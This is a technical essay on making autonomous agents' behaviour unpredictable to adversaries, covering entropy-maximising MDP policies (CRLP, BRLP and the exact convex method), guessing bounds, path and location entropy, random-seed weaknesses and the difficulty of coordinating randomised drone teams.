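Acting at random makes an agent harder to exploit, but it can stop the agent from doing its job. For example, a drone that picks its heading at random is hard to ambush but may spend little time over the region it has to watch. In 2006, Paruchuri and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem. They asked how random an agent's behaviour can be if it must still earn a given average reward.

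The designer doesn't know what the adversary wants and so can't tell which actions most need hiding. The goal is therefore to make all of them hard to predict.

### Why the best decision policy is predictable

Paruchuri and colleagues describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to state j with probability p(s, a, j). The next state depends only on the current state and action.

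Suppose a drone comes to two junctions. At each one it can go on or turn off, and turning off ends the flight. If it goes on at both, it surveys a distant region and gets a reward of 16. Otherwise it gets nothing. If it goes on with probability π₁ at the first junction and π₂ at the second, its average reward is 16π₁π₂. The average reward for a longer task is a product of more probabilities, which makes it awkward to maximise directly.

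The standard way round this is to work with visit frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the average number of times per run that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The best decision policy then comes from a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(j, a) = αⱼ + Σ p(s, a, j) x(s, a) for every state j, with every x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here αⱼ is the probability that a run starts in state j. The constraint means that the number of visits to a state equals the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. In the drone example, the reward is 16 times the frequency of going on at the second junction, with no products of variables. The frequencies are finite only if every run eventually ends or later visits count for less, as in the discounted version in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

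Once the computer has found the best frequencies, dividing by the total number of visits to each state gives the action probabilities:

π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

These probabilities are usually 0 or 1. The constraints of a linear programme enclose a region with flat sides, and at least one of its corners is optimal. A corner has at most as many positive frequencies as there are equations, and there is one equation per state. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive frequency, so if the agent visits every state, it has exactly one action for each. Grand-Clément notes that optimal policies can also be random, but only when several actions are equally good or in states the agent never reaches.

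An extra constraint, such as a limit on fuel, can make some randomness necessary. But one extra constraint allows only one more positive frequency at a corner of the feasible region, so the agent would need to randomise in just one state. An adversary could still predict its action in every other state. A designer who wants more randomness must require it explicitly.

### Measuring randomness over a whole task

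For a set of probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

An agent's choice has an entropy of 0 bits if one action is certain and 2 bits if four actions are equally likely. Paruchuri and colleagues chose entropy as their measure because it sets a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions an adversary needs to identify the action.

An MDP has a separate choice in every state, so they defined a weighted entropy, which multiplies the entropy of each state's choice by the average number of visits to that state and adds up the results. In terms of frequencies, it is

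H_W = −Σ x(s, a) log₂ [x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)].

Suppose the drone continues with probability 3/4 at each junction. Each choice has 0.81 bits of entropy, but the drone reaches the second junction on only three flights in four, so its weighted entropy is 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.81 = 1.42 bits. Paruchuri and colleagues also tried an unweighted sum, which would be 1.62 bits here. This sum gives a state the agent almost never visits the same weight as any other.

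### The most random behaviour above a reward floor

Their first algorithm adds one constraint to the linear programme, a reward floor:

Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ E_min.

It then maximises the weighted entropy instead of the reward. If the floor equals the highest possible reward, E*, the agent must behave optimally and can randomise only between equally good actions. Lowering the floor leaves more room for randomness.

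Suppose a drone has a task with a single state. Each day it chooses one of four routes, with rewards of 10, 6, 2 and 2. Always flying the first route gives an average reward of 10, and choosing each route with equal probability gives 5. The operator requires an average of at least 8.

At the best solution, no small shift of probability between routes can raise the entropy while keeping the average reward at 8. This makes each route's probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the route's reward and λ is a constant that depends on the floor. For a floor of 8, the probability triples with every 4 extra units of reward, so the four routes have probabilities in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1 : 1, or 9/14, 3/14, 1/14 and 1/14. The average reward is (90 + 18 + 2 + 2)/14 = 8, and the entropy is 1.43 bits.

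The same exponential form appears in MDPs with many states. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) studied agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, a common technique in reinforcement learning. In each state, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its advantage, which measures how good the action is, including its later consequences. Choosing the size of the bonus has the same effect as choosing the reward floor. A larger bonus gives more randomness and less reward.

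The entropy problem can be solved efficiently and reliably, for reasons given below. Paruchuri and colleagues thought that no efficient method was guaranteed to solve it, so they designed two faster algorithms that use only linear programmes.

### CRLP: reserving some visits for a random plan

The faster of the two is CRLP, short for "convex combination for randomization". It starts from two sets of visit frequencies: x*, which earns the highest reward, and x̄, which comes from a very random decision policy. Usually x̄ is the uniform one, in which all actions in a state are equally likely. CRLP mixes them:

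x_β = (1 − β) x* + β x̄.

The reward is a weighted sum of frequencies, so it mixes in the same proportions. If the uniform plan earns Ē, the mixture earns (1 − β)E* + βĒ. Setting this equal to the floor and solving for β gives

β = (E* − E_min) / (E* − Ē).

For the four routes, β = (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4. The drone gives 60% of its flights to the best route and spreads the other 40% evenly over all four, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits. (If the floor were below 5, the uniform plan would already satisfy it and there would be nothing to calculate.)

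Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this mixture earns the highest reward of any plan in which every frequency is at least β times its value in the uniform plan. Once these minimum frequencies are met, the remaining problem is the original reward problem scaled by 1 − β, so x* is still its best solution.

CRLP has less entropy than the exact solution because it treats all the inferior routes alike. It flies the route that pays 6 no more often than those that pay 2, although randomising with the better one costs less. An adversary's best single guess is right 70% of the time under CRLP and 64% under the exact solution. The gap between the two methods is largest when the operator can give up only a little reward:

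| Reward floor | Entropy with CRLP | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

The operator gains the most randomness by giving up the first unit of reward. Accepting a reward of 9 instead of 10 provides almost half of the available entropy, while going from 6 to 5 adds only 0.06 bits.

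### BRLP: a minimum probability for every action

CRLP has another weakness in tasks with several states. It mixes visits, so it adds little randomness in states that the uniform plan rarely reaches. The drone has this problem at the second of its two junctions, which it would reach on only half its flights if it chose evenly at each junction.

BRLP, short for "binary search for randomization", sets a minimum for the action probabilities instead of the visits. With a uniform plan and |A| actions, it requires every action to have a probability of at least β/|A| in its state. In terms of frequencies, this is

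x(s, a) ≥ (β/|A|) Σ_b x(s, b),

which is still a linear constraint. For any given β, a linear programme finds the highest reward that such a plan can earn.

There is no longer a simple formula for β, because the reward doesn't fall in a straight line as β rises. BRLP therefore searches for it, starting at β = 0.5 and solving the linear programme at each step. If the reward is above the floor, BRLP tries a higher β, which adds randomness. Otherwise it tries a lower one. Each step halves the remaining range, and the search stops when the reward is close enough to the floor.

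With the four routes, β = 0.5 earns 7.5, which is too little. The search then tries 0.25, which earns 8.75, and 0.375, which earns 8.125, and converges on 0.4. CRLP gives the same answer, because with only one state the two constraints are identical.

They differ at the two junctions. Going on at both earns 16, and choosing evenly earns 4. For a floor of 9, the drone has to reach the distant region on 9 flights in 16. All three methods achieve this, but they distribute the randomness differently:

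| Method | Goes on at junction 1 | Goes on at junction 2 | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRLP | 71% | 79% | 1.39 bits |
| BRLP | 75% | 75% | 1.42 |
| Exact maximum | 78% | 72% | 1.43 |

CRLP makes the drone more predictable at the second junction than at the first, while BRLP makes it equally random at both. Under the exact solution, the drone goes on more often at the first junction, because turning off there gives up the chance to make a second random choice.

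BRLP also lets a designer use partial knowledge of the adversary. If the adversary can't attack the agent in a certain state, randomising there has no benefit, so the designer can set that state's minimum probabilities to zero. CRLP can't do this, because the altered x̄ would no longer be a plan the agent could follow from start to finish.

Both algorithms also work for some agents that can't observe their state directly, such as a drone with a noisy sensor. The designer replaces the states with the agent's possible beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every state. Paruchuri and colleagues limit this to tasks of fixed length with known initial beliefs. The number of possible beliefs can grow very quickly with the length of the task.

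### The test on ten simulated flights

Paruchuri and colleagues compared the methods on 10 randomly generated MDPs, each representing a drone's flight over 28 to 40 regions. An action could take the drone to one of four other regions, with random transition probabilities and rewards. The reward floor ranged from 50% to 100% of the maximum.

| Method | Speed | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | Slowest | About 10% more than BRLP |
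| BRLP | About 7 times faster than the exact method | Reached the maximum at a floor of about 50% |
| CRLP | About 4 times faster than BRLP | About 18% less than BRLP |

At a floor of about 50%, the exact method and BRLP both reached the highest possible entropy, which averaged 8.89 over the 10 MDPs. This is far more than the 2 bits of a single choice among four actions because weighted entropy adds up over all the choices in a flight. CRLP never reached the maximum in the tested range. At a floor of 100%, the drone's behaviour was deterministic.

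Paruchuri and colleagues also report results for both linear methods at β = 0.4, where CRLP earned a reward of 26.29 with an entropy of 5.44, and BRLP earned 25.57 with an entropy of 6.82. This comparison slightly favours BRLP because its reward was lower. But interpolating between BRLP's results for β = 0.2 and β = 0.4 suggests that it would still have an entropy of about 6.2 at CRLP's reward.

They concluded that BRLP offered the best compromise, with CRLP as an alternative when time is short. The finding that full randomness halves the reward is less general, because it depends on how well an agent does by acting at random. When rewards are random, a wrong choice is unlikely to be disastrous. At the two junctions, choosing evenly earns only a quarter of the maximum. In a task that requires ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, it would earn about a thousandth.

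### The exact problem is convex

Paruchuri and colleagues developed CRLP and BRLP because they believed that weighted entropy was neither convex nor concave in the visit frequencies. A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Under linear constraints, any local maximum of a concave function is also the global maximum, and standard methods can approximate it to any required accuracy in polynomial time. Without concavity, a solver may stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

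Weighted entropy is in fact concave. Take one action in one state, and let x be its frequency and y the total number of visits to the state. The action contributes −x log(x/y) to the weighted entropy, so it is enough to show that x log(x/y) is convex in x and y together. If x changes at rate u and y at rate v, the second derivative (using natural logarithms) is

u²/x − 2uv/y + xv²/y² = (1/x)(u − xv/y)².

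A square divided by a positive number is never negative, so the function curves upwards or is straight in every direction. Since y is a sum of frequencies, each term is also convex in the frequencies. The sum of the terms is therefore convex, and the minus sign makes it concave. The flow equations and the reward floor are linear, so the exact problem is a convex programme.

Averaging the visit frequencies of two plans can't reduce the weighted entropy below the average of the two plans' weighted entropies. To see why intuitively, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which plan to follow for the whole run. Its average visit frequencies are then halfway between those of the two plans. An observer who can't see the coin is, on average, at least as uncertain about the next action as one who can.

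The claim is correct for the unweighted sum of state entropies. Suppose that under plan A, the drone goes on at the first junction on 20% of flights and then always turns off at the second. Under plan B, it goes on at the first junction on only 2% of flights and then chooses evenly. Averaging the visit frequencies of the two plans gives these results:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Mean of A and B | Plan with averaged visits |
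|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 0.72 bits | 1.14 bits | 0.93 bits | 0.77 bits |
| Weighted entropy | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Plan A reaches the second junction ten times as often as plan B, so after averaging, the drone nearly always turns off there and most of plan B's randomness disappears. The averaged plan's unweighted sum is lower than the mean of the two plans' sums, so the function isn't concave. It isn't convex either, because averaging two different deterministic plans can raise the sum above zero.

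Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues repeated the claim about weighted entropy in a 2009 journal article, *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*. They attributed the difficulty to action probabilities being ratios of frequencies. The ratio does cause trouble in the unweighted sum, but multiplying by the number of visits removes that trouble in the weighted version.

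Later work agrees that weighted entropy is concave. Neu and colleagues proved an equivalent result in 2017 and remarked that it was "not immediately obvious". Earlier proofs had covered only tasks in which the agent never returns to a state. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, explicitly corrected the 2006 paper. They treated that paper's problem as a special case of their own, in which each action has only one possible outcome, but the calculation above doesn't involve transition probabilities, so it holds for any MDP.

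Similar proofs appear in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) and in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023), which also allows a bonus for spreading visits over many states. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states a stricter version of the result, that only one set of frequencies achieves the maximum in a discounted MDP where a run may start in any state.

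The correction weakens the case for BRLP. Savas and colleagues compared it with the exact method on a random MDP of 200 states, which grew to 800 after they added a record of the agent's progress on its task. They required a minimum probability of completing the task instead of a minimum reward. The exact method took at most 155 seconds and BRLP at most 92, so BRLP was less than twice as fast. The problems and software differed from those used in 2006, so the two speed ratios aren't directly comparable. But a designer with a modern solver can usually start with the exact method. BRLP remains useful when only a linear solver is available, or when every action needs a guaranteed minimum probability.

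### Requirements beyond the average reward

A uniform plan gives every action some probability, including any that the security policy forbids, so the designer has to remove forbidden actions from the MDP before calculating anything. A reward floor doesn't rule them out, because a high reward elsewhere can make up for an occasional forbidden action.

Other rules can be added as linear constraints, which leave the exact problem convex. Suppose a norm requires the drone to fly each of the four routes on at least 8% of days. With a reward floor of 8, the best probabilities change from 9/14, 3/14, 1/14 and 1/14 to 0.66, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.08. The entropy falls by less than 0.01 bits.

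However, such a constraint applies only to the average. A route with an 8% probability of being flown each day has about one chance in twelve of not being flown in a given 30 days. To guarantee a visit every month, the designer would have to include the time since the last visit in the state and make the drone fly the route once the deadline arrives, which would make that flight predictable.

Tasks without a time limit need another constraint. Suppose an agent can either wait or finish, and finishes with probability δ at each step, so it makes 1/δ choices on average. Its weighted entropy is 2 bits when δ = 0.5 and 8.1 bits when δ = 0.01, and it keeps growing as δ shrinks. Savas and colleagues show that no decision policy maximises weighted entropy in such cases, and they limit the expected number of steps, which is also a linear constraint. Even with a limit, an agent with high weighted entropy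 can be easy to predict. The agent with δ = 0.01 waits 99% of the time, so its next action is almost always obvious.

Finally, a policy with an acceptable average reward can still do badly on some days. With CRLP's probabilities, the drone flies a route with a reward of only 2 on one day in five, and with the exact solution on one day in seven. An operator who can't accept that has to rule out the two routes with that reward. The drone can then average 8 by choosing evenly between the routes with rewards of 10 and 6, but its entropy drops from the exact solution's 1.43 bits to 1 bit.

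## How hard does randomisation make it to predict the next action?

An adversary who watches a drone for long enough can learn its decision policy. If the drone makes a fresh, secret random draw at every step, there is an exact limit to what that knowledge is worth. Suppose the adversary knows the current state s, the probability π(s, a) of each action a, and everything the drone has done so far. It then guesses action a with some probability q(a), which can depend on all of this. Because the draw is independent of everything the adversary knows, the chance that the guess is right is

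Σₐ q(a) π(s, a) ≤ maxₐ π(s, a).

The left side is a weighted average of the action probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The adversary reaches this limit by always guessing the most likely action. The guess probability is therefore the highest probability that the decision policy gives any action in the current state. With four equally likely routes, it stays at 25% no matter how many days pass.

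The argument fails if the draws aren't independent. For example, if an agent visits four servers once each in a shuffled order, an observer who has seen the first three visits can predict the last with certainty.

The four routes have rewards of 10, 6, 2 and 2. With a reward floor of 8, the guess probability was 64% under the exact maximum-entropy solution and 70% under CRLP. Choosing evenly between the two best routes also earns 8 on average and lowers the guess probability to 50%.

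No policy that earns 8 can have a guess probability below 0.5. If every route has a probability of at most m, where m is less than 0.5, the drone earns most by giving m to each of the two best routes and the remainder to the others. That earns 12m + 2, which is less than 8. In a larger task, a designer can impose the same kind of cap with the linear constraint x(s, a) ≤ m Σ_b x(s, b), and search for the lowest workable m much as BRLP searches for β.

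### Asking until the answer is certain

Some adversaries can guess more than once. A spy who can check the drone's instruments might ask "Is it route A?", then "Is it route B?", and so on. On average, such an adversary needs at least as many yes-no questions as there are bits of entropy in the drone's choice of route.

To see why, suppose a plan of questions identifies action a after ℓ(a) answers. Each action must produce its own sequence of answers, and no complete sequence can be the beginning of another, because the adversary stops once it knows the action. A sequence of ℓ answers uses up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all possible continuations, so these fractions add up to at most 1. If p(a) is the probability of action a, then

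H − Σ p(a) ℓ(a) = Σ p(a) log₂ [2^(−ℓ(a)) / p(a)] ≤ log₂ Σ 2^(−ℓ(a)) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average.

Huffman's procedure, a standard method from data compression, finds the plan with the fewest questions on average, and that average is always less than H + 1. Entropy therefore determines the average to within one question. That is precise for a long flight with dozens of choices, but a margin of one question is large for a single choice among four routes, where the entropy is at most 2 bits.

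### What entropy guarantees about a single guess

Fano's inequality connects entropy to the chance of a wrong guess. Let X be the next action, Y everything the adversary knows, M the number of possible actions and e the probability that the adversary's guess is wrong. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the adversary knows Y, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

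The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the adversary's remaining uncertainty into two parts. The first is whether the guess is wrong, which accounts for at most h(e) bits. The second is which of the other M − 1 actions the agent takes if the guess is wrong, which adds at most log₂(M − 1) bits in a fraction e of cases. So if a lot of uncertainty remains, the adversary must often be wrong.

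For the four-route policies, the inequality gives these guarantees:

| Decision policy | Entropy | Wrong guesses guaranteed by Fano | Actual wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum entropy | 1.43 bits | 33% | 36% |
| CRLP | 1.36 | 30% | 30% |
| Two best routes, half each | 1 | 19% | 50% |

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the bound as an exact maximum, so improving it requires knowing more than the entropy and the number of actions. CRLP reaches the bound because it spreads the probability of a wrong guess evenly over the other three routes. The guarantee is weak for the half-and-half policy only because M includes two routes that the drone never flies. With M = 2, the inequality gives the correct figure of 50%.

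The guarantee also weakens as the number of actions grows. Suppose an agent takes one action half the time and otherwise picks evenly from about a million (2²⁰) others. Its choice has 11 bits of entropy, yet the adversary's best guess is right 50% of the time. An even choice among four actions has only 2 bits, but the best guess is right just 25% of the time.

### Different measures favour different policies

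All three four-route policies earn exactly 8, so the operator can choose between them on security alone:

| Decision policy | Entropy | One guess succeeds | One of two guesses succeeds | Questions to identify the route | Attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum entropy | 1.43 bits | 64% | 86% | 1.5 | 1.57 |
| CRLP | 1.36 | 70% | 80% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Two best routes, half each | 1 | 50% | 100% | 1 | 1.5 |

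Among all policies that earn 8, the exact solution has the highest entropy, the half-and-half policy is best against a single guess, and CRLP is best against two guesses.

The last two columns differ because identifying a route is easier than hitting it. Under the half-and-half policy, one yes-or-no question always identifies the route, since "no" means the other one. An attacker who has to hit the right route needs a second attempt half the time. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) calls the smallest possible average number of attempts the guesswork, and notes that trying routes from most to least likely achieves it. Guesswork applies only if the route stays the same between attempts.

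So the operator needs to know what the adversary can do. If one group of attackers can ambush one route each day, the half-and-half policy is the safest of the three. If there are two groups, it is the worst, because they can cover both routes and always meet the drone.

The same disagreement arises when programs leak secrets. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a secret 64-bit number. The first sometimes reveals the whole number, which gives an attacker with a single guess more than a one-in-eight chance of success. The second always reveals only the last 9 bits, which leaves the attacker a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁵, yet it leaks more when leakage is measured by entropy.

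*Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) describes a more general approach, in which the analyst specifies how much the adversary gains from each guess in each situation. This can cover an attacker who partly succeeds by waiting near the right route. Unlike the methods described so far, it requires the defender to know something about the adversary's payoffs.

### The probing experiment

Paruchuri and colleagues tested their approach by simulating an adversary that asks yes-no questions about the drone's action in each state. The adversary knew the decision policy and asked about the most likely action first. It needed more questions as entropy rose, whether it was interested in every state or only some. At an entropy of 8, it needed about 9 questions.

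Both figures are weighted sums over a whole flight. One choice among four equally likely actions has 2 bits of entropy, and the adversary needs 2.25 questions on average to identify the action: one question a quarter of the time, two another quarter, and three the remaining half. Four such choices give 8 bits and 9 questions. Paruchuri and colleagues say that the adversary uses Huffman's procedure, but in their formula the adversary asks about one action at a time. Under Huffman's procedure, the adversary could also ask about groups, such as "Is it A or B?", and would need only 8 questions here.

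In another version, the adversary had a noisy copy of the policy, with wrong probabilities for two actions in every state. On average, it never needed fewer questions than with an accurate copy. The noise cannot help, because asking about the most likely actions first is already the best plan and errors can only change the order. Against the exact four-route solution, for example, an adversary who mistakenly asks about the second route first needs 1.93 questions instead of 1.5. When all actions are equally likely, every order is equally good and the noise makes no difference.

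Paruchuri and colleagues concluded that maximising entropy had made it harder for the adversary to cause harm, but their experiment didn't measure harm, because the simulated adversary never attacked anything. It could ask questions without penalty and always got true answers. Entropy and the number of questions are also calculated from the same probabilities, so it isn't surprising that they rise together.

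A policy with higher entropy can even lead to more harm. If the operator of the four-route drone switches from the half-and-half policy to the exact solution, entropy rises from 1 to 1.43 bits and the adversary needs 50% more questions. But a group waiting on the most likely route meets the drone on 64% of days instead of 50%.

### From one action to a whole path

An adversary may want to predict an agent's whole course of action, so Savas and colleagues maximise the entropy of the agent's path, which is the sequence of states it passes through. Path entropy is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to a state multiplied by the entropy of the state that follows it. It resembles weighted entropy but also includes randomness from the environment, such as wind that blows a drone off course.

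Making an agent's whole path harder to predict can make its next action easier to predict. Suppose an agent can turn left at a junction and finish, or turn right to a second junction with two more exits. If it chooses evenly at both junctions, the three possible paths have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The path entropy is 1.5 bits, and an adversary's best guess of the path is right half the time. To maximise path entropy, the agent turns right at the first junction with probability 2/3. Each path then has a probability of 1/3, and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. But an adversary can now guess the first turn correctly 67% of the time, up from 50%.

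An agent that chooses at random at each junction, instead of choosing its whole path at the start, has no written plan for an adversary to steal. But an adversary who follows the agent can guess again at every step. If the agent makes ten choices, each among four equally likely options, the chance of guessing the whole sequence in advance is about one in a million, while the chance of guessing each next choice is still 25%.

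Savas and colleagues describe the agent's task in temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "always avoid the red squares, and eventually reach the target and stay there". In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid under five increasingly strict tasks, each of which added another square to visit in a set order. It was allowed an average of 33 steps, just enough for the strictest task. An observer who knew the task asked yes-no questions to work out each next square. The observer needed fewer questions as the task became stricter. The number fell sharply for the two strictest tasks, which forced the agent to follow an S-shaped route with little time for detours.

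The method also did better than BRLP on the random MDP from the speed comparison. When the agent had to complete its task with a probability of at least 50%, predicting its path took about twice as many questions as it did with BRLP. But some of that advantage comes from chance in the environment, and an adversary who could predict those chance events, for instance by forecasting the wind, would remove that part.

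*Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Savas, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) extends this work to agents that can't observe their state exactly. It proves that poor sensors never increase the maximum path entropy. An agent with perfect sensors could always act as if its observations were noisy, so it can do anything an agent with poor sensors can.

Finding the best policy is intractable in general for an agent with poor sensors, so the agent had a small memory with a fixed number of settings. In one example, it had to reach its target with certainty but received the same observation everywhere. With a single memory setting, it had to take the shortest path and its entropy was zero. More settings let it vary its path, but having more than five brought no further gain in the tests.

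### Tasks that never end

Patrols have no last step, so their total entropy can grow without limit. The usual measure is therefore the entropy rate, the long-run average entropy per step. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* compares the two measures for a robot that had to keep returning to certain squares for ever. A policy designed to maximise total entropy randomised only at the beginning, then settled into a fixed routine, and an observer needed no questions to predict the routine. Under the policy with the highest entropy rate, the observer needed an average of 2.56 questions per step.

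That policy wasn't uniform either. The robot chose evenly among its moves only in the centre of a region. Elsewhere it favoured some moves over others, because a robot beside a wall has fewer moves to choose from and does better to avoid walls.

A second experiment had a robot carry data between two kinds of station, with a limit on the number of steps between collecting data and delivering it. In one region, the limit had this effect:

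| Steps allowed for delivery | Highest entropy rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits per step |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 1.18 |

When the robot has to deliver in one step, it has no choice of action. Allowing a few extra steps restores most of the randomness. But even at 0.86 bits, each step is only about as uncertain as a choice between two moves with probabilities of 72% and 28%.

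### A random route to a known destination

When a task requires an agent to reach a particular place, the agent's destination is certain, however random the route. In one of the 2021 experiments, an agent crossed a building with four rooms in 12 steps, the fewest possible. The policy with the highest entropy sent it through either of two rooms with equal probability, so an observer could only guess which. But the observer knew where the agent would be after 12 steps, so an adversary able to wait there would not need to predict the route.

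Maximising entropy can reveal where an agent will be. The robot that had to keep returning to certain squares could have done so in either of two parts of its workspace. Under the policy with the highest entropy rate, it always settled in the larger part, where it had more room to vary its movements. An adversary who knows how the designer chose the policy can predict which part the robot will settle in.

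An adversary who doesn't know the destination can often infer it. Suppose an adversary thinks a drone is equally likely to be heading for a depot in the east or one in the west. At each step, the drone moves towards its depot with probability 3/4 and away from it with probability 1/4. A step east is three times as likely if the drone is heading for the eastern depot, so each one triples the odds of that depot. Once the drone has taken three more steps east than west, the odds are 27 to 1, and the adversary can name the depot with 96% confidence, but its guess of the next step is still right at most 75% of the time.

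More randomness along the way only delays this inference, because the drone eventually has to move towards its destination. The operator can hide the destination for longer by choosing a route that would suit either depot. If either depot would do, the drone can also choose between them at random, as late as possible.

Path entropy doesn't capture this problem, because it adds up the uncertainty at each step. An adversary lying in wait cares about the entropy of the agent's location at a particular time. In the building with four rooms, for example, path entropy is positive but location entropy is zero at the end. Conversely, a robot on a fixed loop that started at an unknown square has high location entropy until somebody sees it, even though its steps are completely predictable.

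In *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) study how to keep location entropy low at all times after an initial period, for example when modelling how drug molecules concentrate in parts of the body. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, and that even approximating the lowest achievable value to within a small fixed error is hard. But keeping location entropy high over a fixed number of steps is a convex problem, because the location probabilities are sums of visit frequencies and entropy is concave in them. The hardness result therefore doesn't apply to a defender who wants to hide an agent's location.

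They also show that memory isn't needed to maximise total path entropy when that maximum is finite, but it can help to control location entropy. In one example, a policy that tracked only whether the current step was odd or even kept location entropy lower than any policy without memory could.

Randomising can also make an agent's location more certain. In another example, an agent chooses between two actions. Each leads to one of five equally likely states, but one action takes a step longer. Location entropy peaks at 2.32 bits if the agent always chooses the same action, but at only 2.16 bits if it tosses a fair coin, because only half the probability is then spread over five states at any one time.

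### Retries, leaks and seeds

With n actions, the guess probability can't be lower than 1/n. Usually only some of the actions are useful, and if only one is, randomisation can't help. On the four routes, the lowest possible guess probability is 75% if the operator requires an average reward of 9, 50% for 8, 42% for 7 and 33% for 6. It reaches 25% only at 5, half the maximum reward.

Even a low guess probability gives little protection if the adversary can keep trying. Suppose a drone chooses evenly among four routes each day, and attackers wait on one of them. With a guess probability g, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

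1 − (1 − g)^k.

For g = 0.25, the attackers have a 25% chance of finding the drone on the first day and a 94% chance of finding it at least once in ten days. Drawing a new route each day prevents them from ruling out routes they have already tried, so they need an average of 4 attempts to find the drone, compared with 2.5 if it kept to one route. But to keep the risk over ten days below 10%, the drone would need nearly a hundred equally likely routes.

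It's usually easier to penalise failed attempts. If the operator catches the attackers after half of their failures, their overall chance of success is 0.25/(1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, even if they would otherwise have kept trying indefinitely. If it catches them after every failure, the chance stays at 25%. Randomisation therefore works much better with detection and sanctions, as long as the attackers can't return under a new identity.

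The adversary may also have side information, such as how much fuel the drone has taken on. One truthful yes-no answer can at most double the guess probability. For example, learning whether a drone with four equally likely routes turned north or south might leave two candidates, which raises the guess probability from 25% to 50%. Against the exact four-route solution, learning whether the drone is on its most likely route raises it from 64% to 86%. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone point out that such information, for instance from social networks, is often inaccurate or out of date, and propose a measure that takes the adversary's beliefs into account. An adversary who trusts a false tip can do worse than one with no tip, but a defender can't count on this and should assume that the information is correct.

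The last weakness is in the source of the random numbers. Most programs use a generator that calculates a long sequence from a short starting value, the seed. The sequence contains no more entropy than the seed, however random it looks. Suppose an agent uses the time of day in seconds as its seed, which has 86,400 possible values, or about 16.4 bits. An adversary who knows the program can generate all 86,400 sequences and compare them with what the agent does. If the agent chooses among four actions, each observed choice eliminates about three-quarters of the remaining wrong seeds. After twelve choices, the correct seed is almost certainly the only one left, and the guess probability rises from 25% to 100%.

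Reusing a seed is just as dangerous. An agent that restarts with the same seed every morning repeats the previous day's choices, and two agents that share a seed reveal each other's choices. The operating system's cryptographic generator avoids both problems because it collects unpredictable data from the hardware. The agent must then follow the draw, but language models may not do so, since they tend to favour certain options when they choose "at random" themselves.

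## How can a team randomise without losing coordination?

When agents have to act together, one agent's randomness can confuse its teammates as well as an adversary. Paruchuri and colleagues illustrate this with two drones that protect food convoys but can't communicate with each other. The convoys pass through two regions, left and right, one of which contains a landmine. At each step, a drone can strike left, strike right, or use a sensor that gives a noisy indication of where the mine is. The drones destroy the mine only if both strike its side at the same time. If one strikes left and the other right, they damage the road, leave the mine in place and incur a large penalty.

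If each drone tosses its own fair coin to choose a side, the two will clash half the time. If each chooses left with probability 0.9 instead, they still clash 18% of the time, and an adversary who guesses "left" for either drone is right 90% of the time.

### Why planning for a team is so hard

The drones' task is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, several agents act at once and share one reward. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own observations. A planner can work out all the policies together in advance, but the agents have to carry them out separately.

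A single agent with a noisy sensor can plan from its beliefs about the state, but that isn't enough in a team. A drone that is 80% sure the mine is on the left also needs to predict what the other drone will do, which depends on what the other drone has seen. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues explain in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) that the agents have no common belief to plan from.

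The number of possible plans therefore grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations per step, a three-step plan must specify an action for the start, for each first observation and for each pair of observations. That makes seven choices, each among three actions, so there are 2,187 plans per drone and 4.8 million pairs of plans. Four steps give about 200 trillion pairs, and five give about 4 × 10²⁹.

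*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this kind of planning is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a fixed number of steps. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No efficient method can exist for them, whereas somebody may yet find one for NP-complete problems, such as designing a useful social law.

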